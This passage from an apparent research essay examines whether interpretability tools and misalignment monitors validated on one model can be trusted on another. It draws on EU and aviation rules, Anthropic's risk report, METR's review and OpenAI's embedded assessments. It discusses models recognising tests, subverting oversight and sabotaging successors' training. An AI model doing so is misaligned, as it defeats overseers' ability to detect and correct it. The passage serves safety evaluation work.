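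Whichever approach the author takes, the safety case needs revising when the model or the evidence changes. Anthropic later wrote a separate sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report, from 11 February and 3 March, and explained publicly how its reviews differed. It also promised another review if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinions. An author could apply the same rule to interpretability tools by listing the changes that would require validating a tool again.

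### EU and aviation rules on reusing evidence

Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must already have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.

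The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise. The model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on relevant benchmarks. And it must have no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. A company that meets these conditions can avoid some of the Code's requirements for independent outside evaluation.

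This provision will rarely help with a new frontier model, which normally scores higher than its predecessors. It suits a smaller or slightly modified version of an existing model. It also compares only the risks of the two models, so it doesn't settle whether a tool tested on one works on the other. A probe could fail on a model that is weaker and safer than the reference model if the two models have different layouts.

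OpenAI uses its own process to assess systemic risks (the EU's term for the most serious risks) from some models it has deployed only internally. The concern there is that a model might get around oversight, and developers are most likely to use white-box tools for this kind of risk.

DO-330, an aviation standard from 2011, describes how to qualify the software tools that companies use to write or check aircraft software. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. How much testing it needs depends on whether it could put an error into the aircraft's software or could only fail to detect one, and on how dangerous such an error would be.

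An aviation engineer would see little need to qualify an interpretability tool that is used only to find problems, as long as people check every lead. But if a developer uses the tool to rule problems out, and skips other checks because it found nothing, the tool's misses become a safety issue and the engineer would want evidence about them.

A company can reuse an earlier qualification if the tool, its requirements and the environment it runs in have not changed. If the environment changes, the company has to analyse the effects and repeat any checks the change could have affected. By this standard, a developer that wanted to use a tool's error rate from model A in a safety case for model M would have to explain which parts of the old validation still hold and repeat the rest.

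It is harder to establish in advance where an interpretability tool will work than where most aviation tools will. A program that checks aircraft code can have a specification that names the programming language it accepts, and that specification also covers the next project in that language. No one can write an equivalent specification for a deception probe, because no one has found a set of model properties that reliably predicts whether the probe will work. The developer usually also has to retrain the probe for the new model, so the tool changes as well as the model it is used on.

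### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic organised the misalignment part of its August 2026 risk report as eight claims connected by a core argument. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Four separate arguments support the third claim.

| Basis of the argument | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this basis | What has to carry over |
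|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Findings about earlier models to newer ones |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely | Findings from deliberate experiments to ordinary training |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely | Knowledge of the training to its effect on the model |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely | The reliability of the tests and tools to these models |

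Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", while the overall claim is "very unlikely". The arguments therefore have to reinforce each other, which they do less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them. If it tested those models with methods that miss the same problems as the current ones, the first and last arguments could fail for the same reason.

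Anthropic accepts that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken any argument from earlier models. It also accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment. White-box tools could help by detecting when a model recognises a test, but the assessment would then depend on those tools working on the new model.

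In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of this part of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

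METR accepted a case that rests on other evidence, which is one of the four options. Its agreement therefore lends little support to the alignment assessment, where Anthropic uses its white-box tools. If the next models are much more capable, the argument from limited capabilities will weaken, and the case will depend more on evidence that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could comment on Anthropic's evidence but could not measure a tool's miss rate themselves.

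More access would not solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. A stated miss rate for a particular tool on a particular model would be a small example of a claim outsiders could test.

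### OpenAI's plans for safety cases during training

OpenAI wants to apply safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

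If each level brings new behaviour, a tool's results at one level are weaker evidence of how well it will work at the next. This problem recurs during a training run because the model keeps changing, so a safety case for the run has to address it repeatedly. A probe that worked on the first checkpoint may fail halfway through, and the developer would need to test it at intervals to notice.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, gives a practical reason to start early. Apollo argues that outside tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor.

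Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. So far OpenAI has relied partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which the researchers expect to become less effective. A safety case that uses last year's detection rate for such a monitor would therefore probably overstate its reliability. The safety case could at least assume a lower rate for each new model until someone has measured it.

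### What OpenAI's embedded assessors will examine

Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of this from inside OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice |
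| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

Goodfire is the only one whose main task is interpretability. But according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. It fits the approach of using tools to find problems, and the description doesn't commit Goodfire to measuring how many problems its tools miss.

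Apollo Research's work is closer to a test of a safety case. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert oversight, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question asks how reliable detection is on OpenAI's own models, so a good answer would replace part of the transfer claim with direct evidence.

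METR's first assessment could provide a rarer kind of estimate, of how much misbehaviour a monitor misses when nobody has planted any. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the training run, including failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will choose its own priorities and can sample from checkpoints and read the monitoring records. If METR's own search confirmed 20 cases of misbehaviour and OpenAI's monitors had flagged 15 of them, this would suggest that the monitors miss about 25% of cases.

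Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If METR and OpenAI's monitors both tend to find the obvious cases, the true miss rate is higher than 25%. Even so, the estimate would come from natural misbehaviour in a frontier model, which no set of model organisms can provide.

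*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by Transluce, starting in early December. The terms let Transluce's staff read raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documentation, so they can compare the claims in OpenAI's safety cases with the tests behind them. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refuses.

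The agreements limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both organisations can state publicly how these limits affected their conclusions.

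Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. To test a white-box tool properly, assessors would need to run it on the model's activations and fine-tune copies of the model to have known behaviours. By reading a safety case and its supporting documents, they can find out that the author has assumed a transfer claim, but not whether the claim is true.
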